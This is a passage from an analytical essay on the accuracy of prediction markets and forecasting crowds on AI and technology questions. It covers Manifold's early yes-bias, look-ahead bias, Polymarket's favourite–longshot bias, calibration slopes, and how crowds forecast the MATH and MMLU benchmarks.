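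The volume result is probably more useful than the topic score for judging a single AI market. The analysis's rules of thumb are to look for markets that have at least 350 mana of trading and last at least 20 days. These are based on the whole site, though, and the published scores don't break the AI markets down by volume.

### The lean towards yes

New markets on Manifold tend to be priced too high. The author of the topic analysis had no explanation for the early excess of about 8 percentage points. A second study has since found much the same thing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, were mainly interested in markets that people open about their own lives, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. For comparison they also drew a random sample of 6,272 markets about outside events, from users who had never opened a market about themselves. This is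 how far prices in the comparison group overstated the chance of yes:

| Moment | Excess, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Opening | 7.6 |
| 1 day after opening | 5.5 |
| 3 days after opening | 6.0 |
| 7 days after opening | 6.5 |
| Midpoint | 2.7 |
| 7 days before close | 1.3 |
| 1 day before close | 0.2 |
| Last price | 0.9 |

Much of the lean toward yes comes from the starting price. Creators can choose it, but 90% of these markets opened at the default of 50%, and only 41.9% of them resolved yes. In the first day, creators raised the price by an average of 1 point, while other traders lowered it by 4.5 points.

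After that, the excess hardly changed for the rest of the week. The rows for the first week cover slightly different markets, because short markets drop out along the way. But the rows for seven days after opening and seven days before closing cover the same 4,356 markets, since any market that lasted at least a week appears in both. In those markets, the excess fell from 6.5 points to 1.3. Traders did correct the price, but mostly after the first week.

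An early price may be too high because too few traders have moved it from the default of 50%, not because traders are excited about the event. This could matter more for AI than for other topics, because a smaller share of AI markets resolve yes. At a base rate of 31.8%, the default price is about 18 points too high. Neither analysis measures this bias separately for AI markets, so it is unclear whether AI traders correct it faster or slower than others.

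By a rough calculation, New Year's resolutions seem to account for only a minor part of the lean, less than the topic analysis suggests. Chen and colleagues count 98,456 binary play-money markets that resolved yes or no. Removing a third leaves about 65,000, of which the 6,082 markets on New Year's resolutions would be 9%. Those 6,082 markets had an early Brier score of about 0.174, which is what one would expect if their prices averaged 19 points too high and traders couldn't tell which resolutions people would keep. They would then contribute just under 2 of the lean's 8 points, and possibly somewhat more if traders could partly tell.

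In the study by Chen and colleagues, markets that people opened about themselves were priced 9.8 points too high after three days, compared with 6.0 for markets about outside events. Their last prices were still 4.4 points too high, and their final Brier score was 0.105, about twice the 0.049 for outside events. Much of the late correction came from the people whose plans were at stake. AI markets resemble these personal markets only in unusual cases, such as when the creator works at the company in question.

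Some evidence suggests that technology questions have this lean on other platforms too. In *The knowability of the future*, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues examined about one million resolved questions from four platforms, including Manifold, and found that the probabilities were well calibrated overall. But according to Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew article about the work, *A Tel Aviv University Study* (2026), the crowds overestimated the likelihood of events in technology and military conflicts and underestimated it in elections. Technology is much broader than AI, so this is only a hint about AI questions.

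### Long-lived markets and the look-ahead flaw

Many of the most interesting AI questions are about events a year or more away. In the topic analysis, markets that lasted longer had lower early skill scores, and for markets that resolved about a year after opening, the early price added essentially nothing to the base rate. Late skill scores, however, rose with the length of the market. The analysis concludes that distant events are unpredictable only early on.

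Its author was puzzled that the early and late scores diverge. Part of the reason is that the time between the two snapshots depends on how long a market lasts. In a seven-day market, the early snapshot falls on day 3 and the late one on day 4, so the scores can hardly differ much. The snapshots in a year-long market are 359 days apart, so much more can happen between them.

Grouping markets by how long they eventually lasted uses information that nobody had when the forecasts were made. A commenter raised the same objection to the filters. This look-ahead bias can make good forecasts look bad.

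Suppose 100 markets open on 1 January, each asking whether an AI model will reach a certain score before the end of the year. Traders price them all at 40%. Forty resolve yes, on dates spread evenly over the year, and the other 60 resolve no on 31 December. The traders were perfectly calibrated. Now an analyst sorts the markets by how long they lasted:

| Group | Markets | Resolved yes | Early price | Apparent excess |
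|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended by 30 June | 20 | 100% | 40% | −60 points |
| Lasted longer | 80 | 25% | 40% | +15 points |
| All | 100 | 40% | 40% | 0 |

In the long-lived group, the Brier score is 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.21. Always forecasting 25% would score 0.1875, so the skill score is −0.12. The traders seem to lean towards yes and to forecast worse than the base rate would, but only because the analyst moved the markets that quickly resolved yes into another group. The early price of a real long-lived AI market may therefore be more informative than the analysis suggests.

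The seven-day filter has the same effect on a smaller scale, since it removes events that happened quickly and keeps those that never happened. Chen and colleagues' random sample of outside events allows a rough estimate of the effect. In that sample, 31% of markets had closed within a week. That is close to the third that the two filters together removed in the topic analysis, so the lifespan filter probably accounted for most of the removals. Excluding markets that had closed by day 3 doesn't matter, because there was nothing left to forecast. But about 11% of the markets still open on day 3 closed before day 7, and a forecaster on day 3 could not have known which ones to exclude.

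The evidence for a lean towards yes holds up fairly well against this objection. Chen and colleagues' early snapshots include every market in their sample that was still open then, and prices three days after opening were still 6 points too high. Their sample requires at least two traders, which excludes only about 4% of resolved markets. Their midpoint figure has the same weakness as the one in the topic analysis, because the midpoint depends on when the market ended. The finding about long-lived markets has no similar independent support.

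The flaw's effect on the comparison between topics is less clear. Excluding markets that quickly resolved yes should lower measured skill more in topics with many "will it happen by this date?" questions than in topics where the date is fixed, as it usually is in sport. If AI has more of these deadline questions, its early skill is understated. The filter on traders could shift the comparison in either direction. The difference between AI and mathematics is probably too large for either filter to explain, but I wouldn't treat a rank of 42nd as meaningfully different from 55th.

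In the topic analysis, the author found it difficult to avoid look-ahead bias while keeping the same markets in all three snapshots, and announced that the post would become a hidden draft again. No corrected version seems to have appeared.

### Manifold and Metaculus on the same questions

Manifold's AI markets had a Brier score of 0.079 three days before resolution, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.198 Grilo found for Metaculus's Community Prediction on AI questions at resolution itself. The gap may not mean that Manifold's traders are better at forecasting AI, because the questions are different. Metaculus's moderators choose among proposals, whereas anybody can open a Manifold market on a minor matter that is easy to forecast. Grilo's data also stop in 2023.

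A Metaculus employee made a fairer comparison, using 64 binary questions that existed on both sites. (These aren't the 64 AI questions in Metaculus's own track record. The number is a coincidence.) An automated account had copied the questions from Metaculus to Manifold. These are the time-averaged results:

| | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.084 | 0.107 |
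| Log score, with the sign reversed (lower is better) | 0.274 | 0.343 |
| Questions with the better Brier score | 48 | 16 |

A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the questions were independent (p = 0.0001 on a paired t-test). But many were about the war in Ukraine, so one crowd could have scored better on many questions at once by judging the course of the war slightly better. The person who ran the copying account also said he had picked the questions by personal preference, mostly ones about Ukraine and ones from Metaculus's effective altruism category.

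Metaculus had some advantages that had little to do with its method. Its own users had found the questions interesting, and many more people forecast on them there than on Manifold. One commenter thought that some of the Manifold copies had probably received fewer than ten trades and were obviously mispriced, with nobody to correct them. Manifold might have done better with as many forecasters. When asked, the employee leaned slightly towards thinking Metaculus would still have been ahead in that case, but called this mere intuition.

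The comparison doesn't include the number of AI questions among the 64 or a separate score for them. Both crowds' scores were much lower than the 0.207 that Metaculus reports for its Community Prediction on AI, so the 64 questions were probably easier than Metaculus's AI questions. Metaculus's lead on the 64 questions is evidence against ranking the two sites by 0.079 and 0.198, but it doesn't establish which forecasts AI better.

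## What do real-money markets show about AI and technology?

Neither Polymarket nor Kalshi seems to have a published score for AI questions alone. The closest evidence comes from Polymarket's "Tech" category, where traders overpaid for unlikely outcomes, though the error was small in percentage points. Brier scores for technology cover only a few dozen markets on each platform. The high accuracy figures that people quote for the two platforms combine all topics and include many contracts whose outcomes were hardly in doubt.

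### What buyers of technology contracts earned

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, measured returns instead of Brier scores. They calculated what each purchase in 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026 would have earned if the buyer had held it until the market resolved. An average loss means the price was too high.

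The tech category has 4,308 markets and $260 million in purchases, about 1.1% of the money spent on the site, compared with 37% for sports. The study doesn't divide the category further, so AI markets can't be separated from those on other technology.

The table shows the returns on longshots (purchases below 10 cents) and favourites (purchases at 90 cents or more), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

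| | Longshots | Favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Tech, each market counts equally | −20.7% (−35.7 to −5.6) | +0.82% (0.46 to 1.17) |
| Tech, each dollar counts equally | −18.9% (−42.3 to 4.5) | +0.85% (0.23 to 1.46) |
| All topics, each market counts equally | −6.3% (−8.4 to −4.2) | +0.28% (0.24 to 0.31) |
| All topics, each dollar counts equally | −19.3% (−47.0 to 8.3) | +0.83% (0.60 to 1.07) |

This pattern is called the favourite–longshot bias, and economists have known about it from horse racing since the 1940s. It is clear in Tech when every market counts equally, but when markets are weighted by the money bet on them, the interval for the loss on longshots includes zero, so that loss could be due to chance.

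The 19% loss on Tech longshots represents a small forecasting error because the shares are cheap. With each dollar counted equally, the return multiplied by the average price gives the average gap between price and outcome. Every longshot costs less than 10 cents, so the gap for Tech longshots is under 1.9 percentage points. For Tech favourites, it is about 0.8 points. At those rates of return, a 5-cent share would win about 4% of the time and a 95-cent share nearly 96%.

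The same conversion doesn't work when each market counts equally. Across the whole platform, bets on longshots lost 6.3% in the average market, yet longshots won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. An error of half a percentage point is a tenth of a 5-cent price but half of a 1-cent price, so the markets with the lowest prices can have the most influence on an average of returns.

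Polymarket's largest errors were at middle prices, which matter more to somebody checking the odds on an unresolved question about AI. Across all topics, shares bought at 35 to 40 cents won 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, while those bought at 60 to 65 cents won 7.3 points more often. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe report roughly the same pattern in most categories, but they provide only a chart for Tech's middle prices.

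The returns also can't show whether traders expected too much or too little of AI. A longshot is a share in whichever outcome most people don't expect, Yes or No, and the study counts both kinds together. The bias is therefore different from the lean towards yes on Manifold.

Another weakness is that only resolved markets have returns. At the end of the study, 9.5% of the money spent on Tech was in markets that were still open, about twice the figure for the whole site. Results can depend heavily on which markets had resolved. When the analysis was limited to markets scheduled to close at least 90 days before the data ended, the average market's longshot return across all topics rose from −6.3% to +30.7%. With each dollar counted equally, the return stayed negative, at −24.4%.

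Part of the bias may arise because traders have to tie up their money until a question resolves. In June 2026, Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reported Polymarket odds of 3% that a quantum computer would derive a private Bitcoin key by the end of the year and 16% that one would by the end of 2027. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, thought those time frames were probably too optimistic. But a trader certain that it wouldn't happen in 2026 could only have bought No at about 97 cents and earned 3% over seven months. That return is a weak incentive to correct the price, and the same applies to an unlikely AI milestone with a distant deadline.

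Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found no support for a related explanation, that longshot prices stay too high because traders lack the cash to sell them. In some events, Polymarket lets traders use the same dollar to back several outcomes, which reduces the cash they need for selling longshots. If the explanation were right, longshot buyers should have lost less in those events, but they lost slightly more (7.8% compared with 5.9%). The events differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cash requirement.

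### Why grouping by event changes the result

Polymarket groups related markets into what it calls events. For example, an event on which company will lead an AI ranking has a separate yes-or-no market for each company. The 4,308 Tech markets belong to 1,016 events, the largest of which contains 47 markets. At least half of the events contain only one market, so those with more than one must average at least seven.

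Across all topics, bets on longshots lost 6.3% when each market counted equally but gained 4.1% when each event did. An invented example shows how the weighting can change the result. Suppose traders buy longshots at 5 cents in 20 events, and each longshot pays $1 if it wins. Nineteen of the events have one longshot each, and one of these wins. The last event has 19 longshots, which all lose to the favourite. Before fees, the traders lose about 47% if each market counts equally but break even if each event does.

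- By event, the winner earns 1,900% and the other 19 events lose 100% each, so the average return is zero.
- By market, the same winner stands against 37 losers, so the average return is −47%.

One surprise in the large event would have changed the second figure far more than the first.

The real reversal has the same cause. Giving events equal weight raised the return by 10.3 points, while the method of combining purchases within each event made almost no difference. But returns did not rise or fall steadily with the number of markets in an event. The average longshot market lost 2% in events with a single market, gained 40% in events with two to five, and lost 34% in events with 26 or more.

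Counting each dollar equally turns the result negative again, because people spent the most on longshots in events where longshots did badly. Excluding the ten largest events reduces the loss from 19.3% to 10.6%.

All three averages are valid, but one weights every contract equally, one every event and one every dollar. For Tech, the paper reports only the averages by contract and by dollar. Its confidence intervals account for markets in the same event moving together, but it remains unknown whether Tech longshots would still show a loss if each event counted once.

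### Calibration by topic and horizon

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025, to test how the meaning of a price depends on the topic and the horizon. Le fitted this equation to each group of trades:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If a is 0 and b is 1, prices are calibrated. A slope b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

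| Topic | Last hour | 1 to 2 days before closing | 2 days to a week | More than a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Prices on most topics are too close to 50 cents more than a month before a question resolves, and political prices are too close to 50 cents at nearly every horizon. If the calibration slope is 1.83 and the intercept is zero, a political contract priced at 70 cents has about an 83% chance of paying out.

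None of Le's six topics is technology. Le's comparison with Polymarket covers only sports, crypto and politics, and 42.5% of Polymarket's markets fall under "Other", which includes technology launches and celebrity news. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) also divides Kalshi's contracts by topic and has no technology category either.

Applying another topic's slope to AI would be risky. For a contract at 70 cents more than a month before closing, the slope for entertainment implies a 69% chance, while those for politics and sports imply 81%. Nobody knows which of these topics AI resembles. Le also found that the statistical model predicted poorly when estimating slopes for a topic left out of the data, and that roughly half of the variation in the slopes was noise.

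The results for politics show how far calibration can differ from accuracy. Political contracts had by far the worst calibration error on Kalshi, 0.117 compared with 0.022 or less for every other topic. They also had the best Brier score, 0.119 compared with 0.156 to 0.185 for the other topics. Their prices were too close to 50%, but they separated the events that happened from those that didn't much better than prices on other topics did.

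Polymarket's prices also did best on politics, according to *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis on 188,509 markets. The Brier skill score was 0.398 overall, 0.565 for politics and 0.264 for sports, the weakest topic. Scores varied so much by topic that the overall figure is weak evidence of how well traders forecast AI.

### Why platform-wide scores look so good

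DL News quoted a defender of prediction markets who called Kalshi "almost perfectly accurate" when judged by calibration. A popular dashboard lists Polymarket's accuracy as 92%, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 cents.

An invented example shows how little such figures can mean. Twenty companies compete to have the top-ranked AI model on a certain date, and exactly one will win. Traders know nothing about them, so each company's market stands at 5%. One market resolves yes and 19 resolve no. The mean Brier score is:

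(0.95² + 19 × 0.05²) / 20 = (0.9025 + 0.0475) / 20 = 0.0475

These prices contain no information beyond the fact that there are 20 equal chances. Forecasting the 5% base rate for every market would also score 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the skill score is zero. Even so, the score is much better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get. The prices are also perfectly calibrated, since 5% of the markets resolved yes, and 95% of them were on the right side of 50 cents.

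With fifty companies instead of twenty, giving each an equal chance would produce a Brier score of about 0.02. A platform can therefore improve its average score by listing more candidates, without anyone forecasting better.

An unsigned analysis of Polymarket trades up to February 2026, *Polymarket's Binary Markets Are Well-Calibrated. Here's What "92% Accuracy" Misses*, found about seven contracts from multi-outcome questions for every standalone yes-or-no question. A day before resolution, about 75% of the multi-outcome contracts had prices below 10% or above 90%, compared with about 54% of the standalone ones.

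Kalshi's prices also cluster near 0 and 100 cents. Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 prices from the last ten days of trading, counting the Yes and No sides separately, and about two-thirds were at most 10 cents or at least 90. If every price were perfectly calibrated, the Brier score would be about 0.09, calculated from the midpoint of each price band. Most of that good result would come from contracts that were never in much doubt.

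Scoring prices close to the result improves the figures further. Suppose that in the 20-company example, news leaks a few hours before the result, and the eventual winner rises to 90.5% while the others fall to 0.5% each. Every error is a tenth of what it was, so the Brier score falls by a factor of 100, to 0.000475. The skill score rises from 0 to 0.99, though the prices a month earlier were no better. Bürgi and colleagues found that the average error on Kalshi shrank each day as closing approached and dropped steeply on the last day.

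Scores are much worse when the outcomes are in doubt. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.187 for Kalshi's prices on 1,367 events, 76% of them in sports. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in the last month before the 2024 US presidential election, the average daily scores for seven battleground states ranged from 0.084 to 0.250 on Polymarket and from 0.094 to 0.281 on Kalshi.

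Platform-wide calibration has a similar problem. Servan-Schreiber cites an average calibration error of only 1.6 percentage points for 347,373 Kalshi markets, measured at the midpoint of their lives. But 88% of those markets were priced between 45% and 50%, and many were short, constantly recurring contracts designed to be close to a coin flip. Their good calibration is almost no evidence that a market on next year's AI models would be well calibrated.

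### The few scores for technology

The only available Brier scores for real-money technology markets seem to be those in Hypermind's July 2026 report, where technology shares a category with science and health. The scores come from Brier.fyi, an independent project that matched questions across platforms and scored each market at its midpoint.

| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Markets on all topics | 259 | 183 |
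| Brier score, all topics | 0.165 | 0.199 |
| Markets on science, technology and health | about 28 | about 37 |
| Brier score, science, technology and health | 0.103 | 0.192 |

Polymarket was more accurate on this category than on its other topics, and Kalshi was about as accurate as usual. With so few markets, the gap between the platforms could easily be luck. The gap is a little under two standard errors if the squared errors have a standard deviation of about 0.2. The two samples also contain different questions, and there is no way to tell how many were about AI.

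Hypermind's own markets scored 0.119 across all topics, ahead of Polymarket and Kalshi. Servan-Schreiber then recalculated the two rivals' scores as if they had Hypermind's mix of topics, which is mostly politics and economics, and got 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi. The report concludes that the three platforms are about equally accurate.

Hypermind wrote this report about itself, and one choice of method probably favours the company. About 39% of its markets have three or more possible outcomes, and the 0.119 comes from scoring each outcome separately, as in the 20-company example. When the report scores all the outcomes of a market together, these markets look weaker than the yes-or-no ones, with a skill against chance of 38% compared with 50%. It is therefore safer to conclude that there is rough equality than that Hypermind leads. Only about 4% of its markets were on science,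 technology or health, and the report gives no separate score for them.

The unsigned Polymarket analysis reports technology separately. It covers contracts priced between 10% and 90% a day before resolution and counts how often the price was on the right side of 50%. This was true for 82% of 62 standalone technology questions, the highest of seven categories, and for 72% of 115 contracts from multi-outcome technology questions, the fifth highest. Even if all the contracts were independent, the standard errors would be about 5 and 4 points, so neither ranking means much. The measure also counts a price of 51% as equal to a price of 89% when the event happens.

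*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports Brier scores between 0.159 and 0.274 for six language models on up to 95 science and technology questions from Polymarket. The models saw only the text of each question. The study didn't score the traders' prices, so these figures don't measure the market's accuracy.

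## Have crowds underestimated AI progress?

Crowds clearly underestimated how well AI models would do on some benchmarks in 2021 and 2022, but this doesn't show that they underestimate AI progress in general. Metaculus users forecast two of the same benchmarks well a year later, and their forecasts for some other measures, such as computing power, were too high.

Crowds could underestimate AI by predicting benchmark scores that are too low, too little economic effect, or too few AI events of any kind. People who say that crowds underestimate AI often merge these claims. The evidence on events mostly suggests that crowds expect too many. Fewer of the AI developments in Dillon's Metaculus sample happened than the crowd expected, and new markets on Manifold are priced too high on average. A crowd can still underestimate benchmark progress, for example by predicting a maths score that is far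 too low while giving too much probability to a product launch.

There is little evidence on economic effects. Metaculus users slightly overestimated a few stock-market and similar indicators, while the median respondent to a survey about 2025 expected only about half the annualised revenue that three AI companies reached, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

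### How to measure bias

For a question about a number, the usual test is where the true value falls in the crowd's forecast distribution:

u = F(x)

Here x is the result, and F(x) is the probability the crowd gave to a result of x or lower. If u is 0.9, the crowd thought there was a 10% chance of a higher result.

When forecasts are sound, u is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average over many questions is about 0.5. A crowd that underestimates progress gets too many values near 1, which raises the average. An overconfident crowd gets too many values at both ends, and its average can still be 0.5. On some measures, such as perplexity (how badly a language model predicts text), a lower number means faster progress, so the analyst has to reverse u for those questions before averaging.

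The test measures how surprising the result was given the crowd's forecast, not how large the error was. A forecast 2 points too low with a very narrow distribution can get the same u as one 40 points too low with a wide distribution.

Pooling different kinds of questions can also hide bias. In a hypothetical example, half of the questions are about benchmarks, and their results all fall in the upper half of the crowd's distribution, spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The other half are about numbers of papers, and their results all fall in the lower half, spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The pooled values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, even though the crowd was too low on every benchmark and too high on every paper count.

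### Forecasts of MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group set up a forecasting contest on Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI model would achieve on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of difficult high-school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and the ability to classify images altered to fool the model.

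These were the forecasts for the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both above the crowd's 90% intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four questions unrelated, two or more results would fall outside them about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both test language models, so one advance could raise both scores. This makes the two misses somewhat weaker evidence against the crowd's forecasts than the 5% figure suggests.

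The MATH result also depended on a single day. Google published the score of its Minerva model on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed, and raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast is still hard to defend, because the crowd had given almost no probability to a score near 50%.

Carelessness or the platform's design might explain these errors, since the prizes came to only about $20 per person per question and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no limit on width. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast. Steinhardt himself had been surprised in 2021 that the Hypermind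 crowd expected a score as high as 52% by 2025.

He then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasoning, in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). Metaculus and Hypermind had forecasts on the same two questions at the time:

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Record in July 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
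| Metaculus median | 74% | about 82% |
| Result in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

This time the results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. Metaculus's distributions were very similar, and he judged them a little better than his own. The two forecasts aren't independent, though, because he had first settled on 71% for MATH and raised it after seeing the Metaculus median.

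Hypermind's traders did much worse on MMLU, where the result was again far outside their distribution. They had until mid-August to enter forecasts, a month longer than Steinhardt, and could have read his post, in which he called their MMLU median too low. Steinhardt thought they did better than Metaculus on MATH, because their distribution was narrower and still contained the result.

Two crowds forecast progress on the same benchmark in the same summer, and only one badly underestimated it. Two questions are too few to show that Metaculus users are generally unbiased about benchmarks, but the result is evidence against the idea that all crowds underestimate progress.

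### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

The largest test on a platform draws on 111 questions that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money for good forecasts. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. Prieto worked out where each result fell in the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when the question closed.

| Type of question | Example | Forecasts were |
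|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a language or image test | Too low |
| Computing power | Performance of the best graphics chip per dollar | Too high |
| Papers | Number of new papers in a subfield by a given date | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Share of the S&P 500 made up of IT companies | Slightly too high, but within chance |
| All together | | Not detectably biased |

In a regression, all three other question types had significantly lower percentiles than benchmarks (p < 0.01), so the difference is unlikely to be luck if the questions are independent. But forecasts on questions about the same indicator at different dates probably tend to be wrong together, so the true uncertainty is larger.

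The pooled result is weak evidence that the forecasts were sound. Prieto used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the share of results that fell below a given percentile and the share that should have. With 69 questions, the test detects only gaps of about 16 percentage points or more at the usual 5% level. It can therefore miss a fairly serious problem, and pooling makes this more likely because the errors on benchmarks and on the other measures partly cancel.

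There probably was such a problem. Prieto found that when a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With well-calibrated forecasts, four times as many results should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. If about half of all forecasts were too optimistic, then more than a quarter of all results fell below the 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have. That gap of at least 15 percentage points is just short of what the test would be sure to detect. The Metaculus Prediction narrows the crowd's distribution, which may have contributed.

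Some of the measures other than benchmarks have little to do with AI progress, so Prieto doubts the conclusion that AI improves quickly on benchmarks while its effects on the world lag behind. Several questions used the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the leading machines had no graphics chips. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon after.

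The tournament's mean log score was only 0.701, against the site's 2.17, but the gap may exaggerate how poorly the tournament's forecasters did. The score measures how much a forecast improves on an even spread, so it depends on how wide the question writer made the range. If the writer doubles the range by adding values that nobody considers plausible, the same forecast gains about 0.69 (with natural logarithms). The whole gap would be explained if the site's ranges were a little over four times as wide as the tournament's, relative to the uncertainty. Still, about 30% of the tournament's forecasts scored no better than an even spread, which is poor.

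Questions with more forecasters did not have better scores, and neither did questions that resolved sooner after closing. The crowds ranged from 25 to 100 people, which is probably past the point where extra forecasters help much.

Metaculus ran an earlier series of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020 with some of its best forecasters and several AI safety experts. The forecasts had a mean log score of 1.766 on the 11 continuous questions that resolved. Prieto found no sign of bias in the forecasts on those questions or on the 23 binary ones, but with so few questions, only a large bias would have been visible.

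### A check from outside the platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its own tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) and experts on the questions' subjects, and they tried to persuade each other as well as forecast accurately. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI later achieved. QuALITY is a benchmark for language models, and the last row covers gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

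| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures are probably the chances each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, or 1 − u in the notation above. If so, well-calibrated forecasts would average about 50%, and both groups' forecasts were too low on every question, though the experts' were only slightly low for QuALITY, at 43.5%.

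The Olympiad question is a slightly unfair test because it asked for the year of the first gold. It could be scored in 2025 only because the event had already happened, and it would still be open if progress had been slower than people expected. Without it, the superforecasters average 12% and the experts 30% on the three remaining questions. If the forecasts were sound and the questions unrelated, an average as low as the superforecasters' would occur about once in 120 tries, and one as low as the experts' about once in eight. The three benchmarks are related, so averages this low are more likely than those figures imply. This is fairly strong evidence that the superforecasters underestimated progress, but only weak evidence that the experts did.

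The experts may have done better on AI because they are more optimistic about their own fields, not because they had better insight. The same optimism would have hurt them on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress and the experts were further off. Direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

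The climate results also rule out one simple explanation of the AI results, that these forecasters expected too little of new technology in general.

### Why were the benchmark forecasts too low?

One proposed cause is anchoring, which means starting from the current record and adjusting too little. Hypermind's MMLU forecast for 2023 fits this explanation well, since the median was only 5 points above the record and the actual gain was 19. Steinhardt had calculated that just combining the strengths of two existing models could achieve about 74%, which was above the crowd's median. One participant later suggested that Hypermind's habit of plotting the current value had lowered less informed traders' forecasts.

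Anchoring doesn't explain Metaculus's forecast for MATH, however. Its users predicted a gain of about 24 points in a year, and the record rose by 19. Anchoring also can't explain why the Hypermind crowd's forecast for altered images and the Metaculus tournament's forecasts of computing power were too high. Both measures normally rise over time, so anchoring should make forecasts of them too low.

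Some forecasters relied on an outdated record. In the first stage of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva had already reached 50.3% around the time they answered, and many seem not to have known. Their later forecasts were much higher. Failing to look up the current record is easier to correct than a general reluctance to expect change, and people do respond to news that reaches them. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that forecasts in the survey about 2025 became more bullish after OpenAI announced its o3 model.

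A sudden jump from new methods best explains why the crowd underestimated progress on MATH in 2022. Minerva combined several improvements, including more training on mathematical text, prompts that made the model write out its reasoning, and a majority vote over many attempted solutions. Sensible forecasts can still miss such a jump. If every year brings an 80% chance of a 5-point gain and a 20% chance of a 40-point gain, the right median forecast is a gain of 5 points, which will be 35 points too low in about one year out of five.

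But while jumps can excuse the crowd's median, they don't excuse its overconfidence. A sound forecast in that situation would have a long upper tail and a 90% interval that included the large gain, which Hypermind's did not. MATH was new and few people had tried it, so a wide distribution would have been reasonable. A commenter later pointed out a precedent on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, where the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

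They also explain the miss on MATH better than they explain the other misses. MMLU scores had been rising more steadily, from 43.9% in 2020 to 60.0% in December 2021 and 67.5% in March 2022 for models given only a few examples. Prieto found no last-minute breakthroughs behind the tournament's biggest surprises, nor any other obvious common cause.

After a jump, forecasters may instead overestimate progress by expecting the new pace to continue. Steinhardt calculated that if MATH scores kept rising at their recent pace, they would reach 85% by June 2023. He assumed progress would be 60% as fast, because it often slows on benchmarks after a large early gain, which gave 71%, close to the actual 69.6%. He later estimated that most of the gain came from a bigger and better-trained base model and from training it on worked solutions. He had listed most of these sources of improvement in advance,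 but forgot that newer models would also train on more data.

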